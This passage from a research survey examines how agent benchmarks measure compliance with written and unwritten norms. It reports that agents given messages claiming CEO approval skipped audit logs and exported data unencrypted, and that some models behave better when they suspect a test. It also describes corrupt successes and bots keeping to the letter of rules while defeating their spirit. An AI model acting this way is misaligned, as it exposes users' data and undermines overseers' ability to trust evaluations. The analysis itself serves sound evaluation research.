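The charter is much less detailed than the 847 rules, so an agent might break a rule because it didn't realise that a general principle required it. But the models complied almost perfectly when nobody pressed them, which suggests that they could usually apply the rules and broke them because of the pressure.

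The main test combined authority with urgency and covered twelve models, all since superseded. GPT-5 completed 98.2 per cent of its tasks with a compliance rate of 35.2 per cent. Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate, 52.1 per cent, and completed 91.4 per cent of its tasks. A small version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest compliance rate, 18.2 per cent.

Appeals to authority reduced compliance the most. When a message claimed that the chief executive had approved an exception, agents skipped audit logs or exported sensitive data without encryption. A chief executive can't waive data protection law, but some of the rules come from voluntary security standards, which a company can decide to depart from. In those cases, whether the agent violated a norm depends on who has the institutional power to grant exceptions and whether the message came from that person. An auditor that checks only whether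 the agent followed the standard can't tell a violation from an authorised exception.

### What the scores measure

For each run, the auditor divides the total severity of the rules the agents broke by the total severity of the rules that applied. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average of these fractions. GPT-5's rate of 35.2 per cent is therefore not the share of its runs that complied fully. Its rate would have been much the same if it had broken about two thirds of the rules in every run.

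MAC-Bench multiplies the success rate by the compliance rate to get a combined score, which is 34.6 per cent for GPT-5. Because this score multiplies two averages, it doesn't show how often an agent both succeeded and complied in the same run.

| | Succeeds and complies | Only succeeds | Only complies | Neither | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25% |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25% |

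Two agents can each have a success rate and a compliance rate of 50 per cent, and so get the same score, even if one never completed a task within the rules and the other did so half the time. The share of GPT-5's runs that succeeded without any violation could likewise be anywhere from 0 to 35.2 per cent. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) avoids this problem by examining success and violations in the same run. It calls a task that an agent completed by breaking rules a "corrupt success", and treats it as a result that a real deployment would have to reject.

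The other new measure is the "Machiavellian Gap", which should show whether an agent sacrifices the rules to finish its task. Let $S_0$ and $C_0$ be the success and compliance rates without pressure, and $S_1$ and $C_1$ the rates under pressure. The gap is

$$\left|(C_0 - C_1) - (S_0 - S_1)\right|.$$

The absolute value makes opposite reactions look alike:

| Reaction to pressure | Success | Compliance | Gap |
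|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks rules to finish the task | 98 to 98 | 98 to 38 | 60 |
| Gives up the task to keep the rules | 98 to 38 | 98 to 98 | 60 |

This flaw doesn't affect the published ranking, because Zhao and colleagues calculate it by subtracting compliance from success. An agent that gave up its tasks would get a negative number, and all twelve models got positive ones. But subtraction has another flaw, since failing at more tasks narrows the gap. Mixtral 8x22B had lower success (81.5 per cent) and lower compliance (21.7 per cent) than GPT-5, yet its gap of 59.8 looks better than GPT-5's 63.0.

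The word "Machiavellian" also implies a motive, but an agent that forgets to make a backup gets the same score as one that skips it because it has worked out that nobody will notice.

### One agent or a team

Zhao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in four frameworks, which are software for organising one or more agents.

| Framework | How it organises the work | Success | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
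| ReAct | One agent alternates between reasoning and acting | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| ChatDev | Several agents debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| MetaGPT | Agents in fixed roles follow standard procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| AutoGen | A hierarchy of agents delegates parts of the task | 96.8% | 38.5% |

One proposed explanation for AutoGen's low compliance is "responsibility diffusion", in which each agent concentrates on its own part, such as writing a database query, and none keeps track of the whole policy. A coordinator can then combine outputs that look harmless individually into a result that the policy forbids.

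That explanation may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The frameworks used the same charter and model but kept their own prompts and role descriptions, so several things changed at once. Dividing a task among agents is probably not enough to weaken compliance, since the ChatDev team complied almost as well as the single agent. AutoGen's weaker compliance could come from its hierarchy or from its prompts, which may push the agents harder to finish. Its high success rate fits both explanations.

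An experiment could test whether diffusion of responsibility or AutoGen's prompts cause the low compliance by having one agent play all of AutoGen's roles, with the same prompts and the whole task in view. Compliance should rise towards the 72 per cent recorded in the single-agent setup if diffusion of responsibility is the cause, and stay low if the prompts are. The result matters because the main ranking of twelve models used AutoGen throughout, so it may partly reflect how well each model works with that framework.

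### Rules with two readings

A test of whether agents follow written rules also needs rules with only one meaning. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) checked whether this holds for τ²-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Each task has one correct outcome, and any other outcome counts as a failure.

The airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy flight, but it lets every passenger upgrade to a better cabin and lets passengers in better cabins change their flights. It doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy passenger and then change the flight. Some agents did this and others refused, and Cao argues that the text supports both choices. Upgrading first to allow the change resembles norm avoidance, as with the orange ghosts in Pac-Man, except that here nobody has decided whether the norm's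 author would object.

Cao found 15 such gaps in the airline policy, which affected 7 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1 per cent of runs on those seven tasks and 64.5 per cent on the rest. For Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3, the difference was only about 5 percentage points. GPT-5 was also the strongest model on the unaffected tasks, so Cao concludes that the affected tasks lowered the scores of models that usually read the policy differently from the person who wrote the answers, and weren't simply harder.

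The size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-5's lower figure comes from only 28 runs, and Cao looked for affected tasks only among those where at least one run had failed. This excluded tasks that every model always solved, so the group's average would have been somewhat low even if ambiguity had no effect. A different kind of evidence comes from a later version of the test, in which the maintainers revised all seven tasks. They now expect the upgrade trick in one task and a refusal in another, although the same clause covers both and its wording hasn't changed.

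The policy of a simulated shop also had two gaps, but they made no difference. For example, the policy is unclear about whether a customer may cancel an order after modifying it. The shop's software rejects any further change once an agent has modified an order, so no agent has to interpret the clause. Regimentation can therefore settle an ambiguity in a policy, although the programmer then decides what the policy means.

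### Norms that agents should already know

Most everyday norms never appear in anyone's instructions. *NormAct*, by Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one behind MAC-Bench), tests whether models follow them anyway. In each of 550 simulated scenes, a model receives a first-person picture and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road, and replies with a list of actions. It could reach the bin by using the crosswalk, as the norm requires, or by breaking the norm. For every scene, the researchers kept a solution that reaches the goal and follows the norm, so the model never has to choose between them.

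GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of runs, followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent, and did both in 20.3 per cent. A broad reminder, such as "please follow traffic rules", raised norm-following to 43.9 per cent and the share of runs that achieved both to 34.5 per cent. Stating the exact rule raised these figures to 63.8 and 50.6 per cent.

The kind of failure also changed. Without guidance, the models overlooked the norm in 47.3 per cent of runs. With the exact rule, this fell to 12.5 per cent, but the share of runs in which they sacrificed the goal for the norm, or the norm for the goal, rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent. In one task, the agent is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. The exact rule raised norm-following there from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of runs in which the agent both followed the norm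 and reached its goal fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent, a drop that would not appear in a compliance score alone.

Some of the lowest scores in NormAct concern duties that arise after the goal is met. When asked to clean the floor with a mop, the models never put the mop back. They also never washed the plate after eating the bread on it. A person might return the mop an hour later, but a run ends when the model judges that it has finished its task, so the model can't return it later. When the instructions required returning the mop, the models did so in half of the runs.

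To find out what the models were missing, Zhao, Song and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro several kinds of help.

| What Gemini 3 Pro received | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small trained model wrote from the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
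| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

General norms hardly helped, while a description of the facts worked almost as well as the rule. The researchers conclude that the model's main difficulty is noticing which parts of a scene matter, and that it less often lacks general knowledge of norms. However, some descriptions did more than list facts. The one for a scene with a private bedroom included an instruction to consider whether to enter, which is close to a reminder, so the table probably overstates how much facts alone help.

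Multiplying averages can also misstate how often runs both reached the goal and followed the norm. In the row for the broad reminder, 78.9 per cent of runs reached the goal and 43.5 per cent followed the norm, which gives a product of 34.3 per cent. The true share was 43.5 per cent, because every run that followed the norm also reached the goal.

### Norms that agents have to discover

A model may know from its training data that people use crosswalks, so to test whether it can learn a norm, researchers need norms that it can't already know. The ability to learn norms is called normative competence. According to Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, it requires an agent to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and then adjust both its own behaviour and what it sanctions in others.

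*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or library with five to nine other agents that follow simple scripts. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queuing in a zigzag. An agent can break the norm, but a red cross then appears on it for everyone to see, and it loses 20 points, compared with the 10 it earns for reaching a goal.

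The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the norm is. It then carries this belief into new episodes, in which the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without a violation.

| | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
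| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models never exceeded 4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44 per cent on the familiar layout and 91 per cent when told the norm, so it mostly struggled to find the norm rather than to follow it. The human figure shows only that people can learn the norms, because Li and colleagues counted the best performer on each one. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, which is about four people per norm.

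The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others act without a sanction. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none of them were sanctioned. The model dropped the rule only when it was sanctioned itself.

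This blind spot matters because sanctions correct some mistakes better than others. A newcomer that believes a rule is laxer than it is will break the real rule and be sanctioned. If it believes the rule is stricter, it may never be sanctioned, and then the only evidence against its belief is that others break the supposed rule without being punished. The school zone example had the same problem, since an overly broad speed ban fitted all the recorded traces. Claude Opus 5's final beliefs included many such extra rules, and 43 per cent of all the rules it wrote down had no basis in the norm. In one case, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas that the community had never enforced.

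A newcomer that doesn't learn the norm can also affect the other agents. When the newcomer was a weaker model, the others took longer to reach their goals and earned fewer points on average. The violations probably weren't the direct cause, because a red cross takes points only from the violator. The others lose points through extra steps and collisions when the newcomer gets in their way. A model that moved without a plan would cause the same losses in a room without norms, so the result doesn't separate the harm of breaking a norm from the harm of moving badly.

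Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement learning programs in the same rooms, and the results show why a test has to measure task performance as well as compliance with the norm. Without penalties, one program reached all its goals on the familiar layout but achieved joint success in only 6.7 per cent of episodes. With penalties for violations and collisions, its joint success rose only to 8.0 per cent, while its task score fell from 100 to 10.7 per cent. It spent more than half of its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of episodes it only waited, which a score for compliance alone would have rewarded.

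Training can make an agent better at spotting when others break norms without making it better at complying itself. After a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, practised judging whether another agent's move broke a norm, its accuracy on norms it hadn't trained on rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but its joint success in the full test stayed at zero. Practising both judging and acting raised joint success to 13.7 per cent, though the model still hardly learned from watching others.

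### Habits that look like norms

NormGym marks each violation immediately with a red cross. Real groups often give less clear signals, and may stop talking to someone who offends them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with NormGym, tested this kind of sanction. Two agents discuss exam questions with a newcomer, but they share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they answer "No response." The 48 norms include using a star symbol, ending with "(end)" and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". The newcomer, which runs on the small model Gemma 3 4B, gives better answers when the others share their reasoning, so it has a reason to learn the norm.

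Agents given only a memory of earlier discussions rarely followed the norm, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's messages. This helped a good deal, but the results varied with the editor and the norm. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the norm 68.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 35 per cent with two smaller models. Norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase were fairly easy to follow, but those that required using a word an exact number of times were hard.

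The researchers then gave some members of the group their own habits, such as using a particular word, which nobody enforced. The editors copied these habits into messages along with the norm, and often copied the habits more frequently. The better an editor followed the norm, the more habits it copied. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the editor concluded that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

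Copying a habit can be reasonable. If the habit has a probability $p$ of being the norm, access to the discussion has value $b$ and copying takes effort $c$, then copying is worthwhile whenever $pb > c$. An extra star takes almost no effort, so a cautious newcomer should include it. One kind of editor was also told to match the communication patterns in the transcripts, with no mention of sanctions, so it did what its prompt required. Editors that compared accepted messages with rejected ones still copied, though somewhat less.

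Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying use up limited space. They capped messages at 200 words and gave the group long habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy less when copying has a drawback. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half. The researchers take this as a sign that the editor kept copying the habits and ran out of space. This evidence is indirect, since long habits could also have made the norm harder to spot, but either way the editor failed to separate the norm from the habits.

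NormGym contains a similar check with a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. This may be because it is stronger than the models in most of the debate experiments, because it had already mastered these norms, or because the red cross identified the offending move. The two studies don't show which of these differences mattered most.

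### Choosing between written and unwritten norms

NormAct and NormGym both compare the same model in the same situation with and without a statement of the norm, and stating it more than doubled joint success in both. Designers who can state a norm should do so, even if a capable agent might be expected to know it. But in neither test does anyone urge the agent to break the norm, and NormGym's penalty is large enough that the agent never gains by breaking it. In MAC-Bench, agents are urged to break written rules and can gain by doing so, and GPT-5's compliance falls from nearly perfect to about a third. A score like 90.7 per cent is a reasonable measure of whether an agent understands a rule, but it poorly predicts whether the agent will follow the rule when a customer or a supposed executive objects.

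Leaving norms unwritten saves the designer work, but each newcomer then has to learn them, and current evidence suggests that newcomers learn mostly by breaking them. This is tolerable for a norm about which door to use. At the lake, however, a newcomer that had to overfish once before it understood the quota could start a decline that ends with no fish. Agents therefore need to know a norm before they act if it protects against irreversible damage.

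Unwritten norms also need someone to enforce them. In both tests of hidden norms, the community already knows the norm and enforces it throughout, while the newcomer only has to comply. Neither test measures whether the newcomer would sanction others, which is also part of normative competence. The tests therefore leave open whether a custom would survive if newcomers gradually replaced the original members, as happens in any open system.

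The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in NormGym, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Current agents may well score higher than the models tested, especially the older ones in MAC-Bench and the small ones in the debates. The problems with ambiguous clauses and combined scores will stay relevant for longer because they don't depend on the model.

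A designer can also combine the two approaches by having one agent learn a group's customs and write them down for the next. Someone would need to check the notes first, because Claude Opus 5 recorded many baseless rules. A program can easily do part of this by comparing each supposed rule with the traces and deleting any that other agents regularly break without a sanction. This would have removed GPT-5.6 Sol's distance rule after a few steps. The program can't delete a habit that every agent shares, because the traces contain no exceptions. As with the robots that all keep right, some agent has to break the habit on purpose to find out whether it is a norm.

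## Whether compliance shows that the system serves its goal

The designer of the fishing quota wants to know whether the lake will last. Waiting to find out could take twelve seasons, and the fish may be gone by the time the answer is clear. Checking whether agents keep to the quota takes one season and gives a separate result for each agent. This makes compliance a tempting benchmark for the whole system. The argument for using it has three premises:

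1. Traces that satisfy the norms meet the goal.
2. The monitor's verdicts are right.
3. Behaviour under test carries over to use.

If all three premises held without exception, a compliance rate of 95 per cent in a large test would mean that at least 95 per cent of runs in use met the goal. If they hold only most of the time, a high score is still some evidence that the system meets its goal, but the strength of that evidence depends on where the premises fail.

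### A sixth agent at the lake

A norm usually achieves its goal only if certain unwritten assumptions hold. The quota of 10 tonnes is based on a full lake and five agents. If a sixth agent arrives, the norm may fail to achieve its goal even though all six keep to the quota.

| Season | Stock at start | Total catch | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40, though the agents want 60 | 0 |

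Every agent complies fully in every season, but the lake is empty in the third. The five original agents behave exactly as they did when the lake was thriving, so no test of them could have revealed the problem.

The best reply is to write the assumption into the norm. Before each season, a registry could announce the stock $S$ and the number of agents $n$, and each agent could then take at most

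$$q = \max\left(0, \frac{S - 50}{n}\right).$$

With a full lake, the adaptive quota gives five agents 10 tonnes each and six agents 8.3. If the sixth agent goes unnoticed for a season and the stock falls to 80 tonnes, the quota drops to 5 tonnes each, which leaves 50 tonnes in the water, and the lake refills. If the remaining fish increase by only half each season instead of doubling, five agents on the fixed quota empty the lake in the third season, while the adaptive quota still holds the stock at 75 tonnes from the second season on.

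This norm depends only on the current state of the lake, so it is simpler than the turn-taking norms that Huang and colleagues needed for their producer with two customers. However, it makes every agent rely on the registry's figures, whereas an agent could follow the old quota by weighing its own fish. An owner who registers two agents also gets two shares, which does not harm the stock but reduces everyone else's share.

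The adaptive quota corrects only the faulty assumptions that the designer noticed. For example, it would fail if boats killed many fish that they never landed. A defensible premise is therefore that compliance achieves the goal within a stated range of conditions. A benchmark should state that range and include runs near its edges, with extra agents and bad winters.

### Harms without violations, and violations without harm

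Complying with some norms defeats their goal under any conditions. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour, where the designer wants no car to stay on the road for more than 35 minutes. A car driving at the limit takes 40 minutes, so a car can achieve the goal only by breaking the norm.

The designer could raise the limit to 20, which allows a trip of 30 minutes, or apply it only to the first half of the road. The designer could also cut the fine from 10,000 euros to 5, so that more drivers break the limit. This would help with the goal, but the designer would be keeping a norm in force while hoping that agents violate it, and compliance would fall as the system improved.

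Agents can also cause harm without breaking any stated rule. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that trading bots will follow the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit. The pricing algorithms had already done something similar in a simulated market, where they learned to keep prices high without making any agreement that a ban on agreements could cover.

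A designer can address this by adding a broader norm, such as "do not exploit your customers", though it will be harder for a monitor to apply. *Claude's constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to train its models, describes a similar trade-off. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), it describes clear rules as predictable and easy to evaluate, but says they tend to miss situations nobody anticipated, to which judgement can adapt. Broadening a norm therefore makes it more plausible that compliance achieves the goal, but also makes the monitor's verdicts more open to error.

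Violations can be harmless or even useful. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats many rules as stored results of an agreement, which save people from negotiating every case again. A sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over. An agent that understood this could consider what the affected parties would agree to now. At the lake, they would probably agree to a larger catch if a disease were about to kill the fish anyway.

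A compliance score would count this catch as a failure. But an agent that may decide when a rule has lapsed can decide wrongly, and in MAC-Bench a message claiming a chief executive's approval often made agents skip a safeguard. It's safer to have the agent request an exception and to record approved exceptions separately from violations, although a request doesn't help if the fish will die before anyone answers it.

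### Wrong verdicts

Monitors make mistakes, and correcting the overall compliance figure for known error rates only partly solves the problem, because some violations do much more harm than others. If a monitor misses ten late reports, the evidence that the lake is safe is barely weaker. But if it misses a single catch of 50 tonnes, and the other four agents take their quotas, only 10 tonnes are left in the lake.

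People can instead reread a random sample of the runs that passed. If they read 200 carefully and find no violation, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of all the passes are wrong. If a single violation could ruin the lake, 1.5 per cent may be far too many, and lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would mean reading about 3,000 runs. The designer may do better to make such violations impossible and use sampling for the rest.

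### Four combinations

Compliance and success can each occur without the other, so it makes sense to record both for every run.

| | Goal met | Goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Norms kept** | The norms may be working, or the agents would have met the goal without them | The norms are too weak, regulate the wrong thing, or assume conditions that don't hold |
| **Norms broken** | The norms are stricter than necessary, or other agents' restraint made up for the violation | Agents may not know the norms, or the sanctions may be too weak to deter them; the norms may also be wrong |

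A single run rarely settles which explanation is right, but many runs give a better picture.

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) counts journeys on a simulated motorway in four groups, according to whether the driver obeyed the speed limit and whether the journey met the goal. It uses 100 simulations, each with 1,500 cars and trucks and a randomly chosen speed limit. A quarter of the drivers ignored the limit. A journey met the goal if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second throughout.

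| | Goal met | Goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit kept | 50% | 44% |
| Limit broken | 3% | 4% |

Drivers complied on about 93 per cent of journeys, which would look excellent as a benchmark score, but compliance was nearly useless for predicting whether a journey met the goal. Only a little over half of the compliant journeys met it, almost the same share as among all journeys. The limits were random, and a thoughtful designer would probably set better ones, but the compliance rate alone would not show whether they were better.

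The researchers then had a program revise each limit by generating stricter, looser and differently scoped versions and choosing the one that best separated good journeys from bad. The original limits sorted 54 per cent of journeys correctly, meaning that good journeys complied and bad ones didn't. The revised limits sorted 78 per cent. On new journeys recorded with no limit in force, the revised limits sorted only 59 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the originals. The program had partly fitted the revised limits to the behaviour of drivers who were already responding to a particular limit.

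### Revising norms in a running system

Another approach is to change the enforcement while the system runs and observe the result. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, tried this on a simulated two-lane ring road. The city's goals are that cars complete a lap in reasonable time and that fewer than 10 per cent of them are at a standstill. The road has either 40 or 100 cars, and an obstacle may block the outer lane. The city can set a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3 for speeding in each of these four situations, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible settings.

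Some simulated drivers are cautious and always comply. The others like to drive fast and will pay up to 0, 1 or 2 to do so. A fine of 3 therefore deters everyone.

The program learns from the data with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Here the arrows run from the situation to compliance, and from both of these to the objectives. For each situation, the program estimates the chance $a$ of meeting the objectives when drivers obey the limit and the chance $b$ when they violate it. If a share $v$ of behaviour violates the limit, the overall chance of success is

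$$P(\text{goal}) = a(1 - v) + bv.$$

A compliance benchmark measures only $1 - v$, the share of behaviour that complies with the limit. Suppose the system meets its objectives 60 per cent of the time when it complies ($a = 0.6$) and 90 per cent of the time when it violates the limit ($b = 0.9$). If a tenth of behaviour is in violation ($v = 0.1$), the system meets its objectives 63 per cent of the time overall. Raising compliance to 100 per cent would lower that to 60 per cent. If the city wants 70 per cent, a third of behaviour would have to violate the limit.

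Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz compared two ways to use these estimates. In the "synergy" method, the program only works out whether more or less compliance would help, then tries the nearest fine that should push drivers in that direction. In the "sensitivity" method, it also calculates how large the change must be, as in the example, and picks a fine to match. Three other methods searched the settings without the estimates.

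| Search method | Average steps to a good setting |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 5.0 |
| Synergy | 14.7 |
| Best search without estimates | 31.5 |
| Worst search without estimates | 209.4 |

These averages cover six scenarios, with two speed limits and three mixes of drivers. In one scenario, with a very low limit of 3 metres per second and mostly cautious drivers, only 10 of the 256 settings were good enough. All ten required some violations in at least three of the four situations, so a city that aimed for perfect compliance would have missed them all. With few cars and an obstacle, between 9 and 17 per cent of behaviour had to break the limit. When the limit was 8 metres per second, the best settings included full compliance in that situation.

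The method requires a perfect monitor and information about how much each type of driver would pay to speed. The researchers also set the target for each scenario after exploring all 256 settings, so they knew that the search could succeed. *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, an earlier version, revised the norms themselves but assumed that agents could not violate them. Nobody has a reliable list of how large a penalty each language-model agent would accept to break a rule, so the program would have to learn this as well.

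### When correlation misleads

Suppose the goal is for drivers to finish a journey without a standstill. The network can estimate that success is more common when drivers violate the speed limit, but this doesn't prove that violations cause success, because traffic affects both. Jams delay drivers and also prevent them from speeding, so compliance can coincide with delays without causing them.

| | Limit kept | Limit broken |
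|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) |
| Heavy traffic | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) |
| All journeys | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) | 68 of 100 succeed (68%) |

Within each kind of traffic, compliant drivers do better than non-compliant drivers by 10 percentage points. Compliance looks harmful in the totals because most compliant drivers were in heavy traffic.

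The ring-road program avoids this problem by keeping separate estimates for each situation, as long as someone has specified which situations to distinguish. Rain, for instance, could make its estimates misleading in the same way if nobody recorded the weather.

Comparing drivers only with others in the same traffic can also be a mistake, because it hides the harm a limit does when the limit causes the traffic. In the motorway simulations, some very strict limits created the jams because compliant drivers slowed down and held up everyone behind them. The records look similar whether heavy traffic was already there or resulted from compliance, but the two cases call for opposite analyses, so the designer has to know which one occurred.

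Another problem is that the formula treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed when $v$ changes. One speeding car may arrive early because the others are driving steadily. If a third of the cars speed, that advantage may disappear. At the lake, one agent that takes 20 tonnes while the others take 5 does no harm, but five such agents would empty the lake in a season.

The ring-road method is partly defensible because it enforces each new fine and then checks the objectives again, so a wrong estimate leads to a failed attempt rather than a permanent mistake. Varying the fine at random from day to day would be better. Traffic could then not influence which fine was in force, and comparing all journeys under each fine would show its full effect, including jams. Random variation is safe on a ring road, but too dangerous for the quota on a lake that can collapse permanently.

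### Rules with no obvious purpose

Some rules seem to serve no goal. The Awá, a people in Brazil, make arrows with dark feathers only and keep them warm in smoke, although cold arrows work just as well. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used 9. The one man who made overlong arrows with bright feathers was mocked. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) use this example in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* to introduce what they call silly rules, where one person's compliance brings no direct benefit to anyone else. They argue that such rules can still help a group by letting members see whether others enforce rules at all.

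In the model, a group member interacts with others and depends on bystanders to punish anyone who breaks a rule. For an important rule, the member gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it from experience and may leave.

Silly rules give members more chances to see whether bystanders punish, with little at stake. If nine out of ten interactions concern silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every one on whom something important depends. A member who happens to meet two non-punishers at the start loses 2 if there are no silly rules, and may leave a good group. With silly rules, the member probably loses almost nothing and can stay to learn more.

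Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents under each set of conditions:

- **Stable groups.** When 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this, silly rules were only a burden. Punishers paid a small cost to signal their readiness in every interaction, and groups with more silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.
- **Unfounded doubt.** When members were unsure but 60 per cent were still punishers, silly rules helped, provided that signalling was cheap. With nine silly interactions in ten, about three quarters of groups survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members.
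- **Real decline.** When only 40 per cent were punishers, staying was a losing proposition. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

A second argument concerns learning. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues had reinforcement learning agents forage for berries, some of which were poisonous with a delayed effect. Agents benefited when others punished them for eating poisonous berries, because punishment is easier to connect with the berry than a later illness is. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry gave the agents more practice at punishing and complying, and helped them avoid the poison. But the taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of learning. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial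 agents*, describes the taboo's effect on welfare as indirect.

Both arguments depend on the enforcement of one rule being evidence about the enforcement of another. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a punisher punishes every violation. This may be roughly true of people, but software often enforces rules separately. A newcomer who sees a registry reject every badly formatted report learns nothing about whether anyone weighs the catches.

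A compliance score therefore shouldn't weight all rules equally. Suppose the lake has a quota and nine customs, such as launching boats from the left jetty. Under equal weighting, an agent that breaks only the quota scores 90 per cent, while one that keeps the quota but ignores four customs scores 60. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of the same error in agents that learn rules by observation. An agent that assumes every enforced rule matters equally will cut back on all of them equally when it can't follow them all, although it should give up the silly ones first.

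Giving the customs a weight of zero would also be wrong if people at the lake use them to judge whether rules still hold. But in the model, the useful information comes from how bystanders treat violations. An agent that always uses the left jetty but never reacts when others don't would get a perfect compliance score and contribute none of that information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether many self-driving cars ignoring silly rules would weaken order among human drivers the way removing the rules would. Nobody has answered this question, and it can't be answered by scoring the agents' own compliance.

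Tests with hidden norms, like the one by Wynn and colleagues, score compliance with arbitrary rules only to measure learning, so the rules don't need to serve a goal.

### From tests to use

Even with perfect norms and perfect monitoring, agents that comply during a test may behave differently outside it. Considerable evidence indicates that language models can often tell when they are being tested. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), leading models distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary use much better than chance. Some models also write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and studies have linked such remarks to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

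A model's suspicion that it is being evaluated might not cause its refusals, since dangerous requests could prompt both. Experiments that intervene on the model are more convincing. When researchers altered the internal activity that represents being in an evaluation, models changed how often they complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being evaluated.

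The size of the distortion depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much this changes its behaviour. If it suspects a test in 40 per cent of runs, and complies in 98 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the rest, the measured compliance rate is $0.4 \times 0.98 + 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.87$, or about 87 per cent. If it never suspects a test in real use, the rate there would be 80 per cent.

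Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test may not fully correct for this. A model can internally represent the difference between a test and real use without writing it down, so some of the remaining runs may be affected too. The discarded runs may also be the most tempting or dangerous ones, which would leave a set that is too easy.

Another option is to suppress the awareness by altering the model's internal activity. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this approach. Suspecting a test of formatting skills is different from suspecting a test of obedience, and a method can reduce the total number of remarks about being tested without reducing the kind that matters for safety. Unrelated alterations have sometimes worked as well as those designed to suppress awareness, so it is hard to know what either kind changes.

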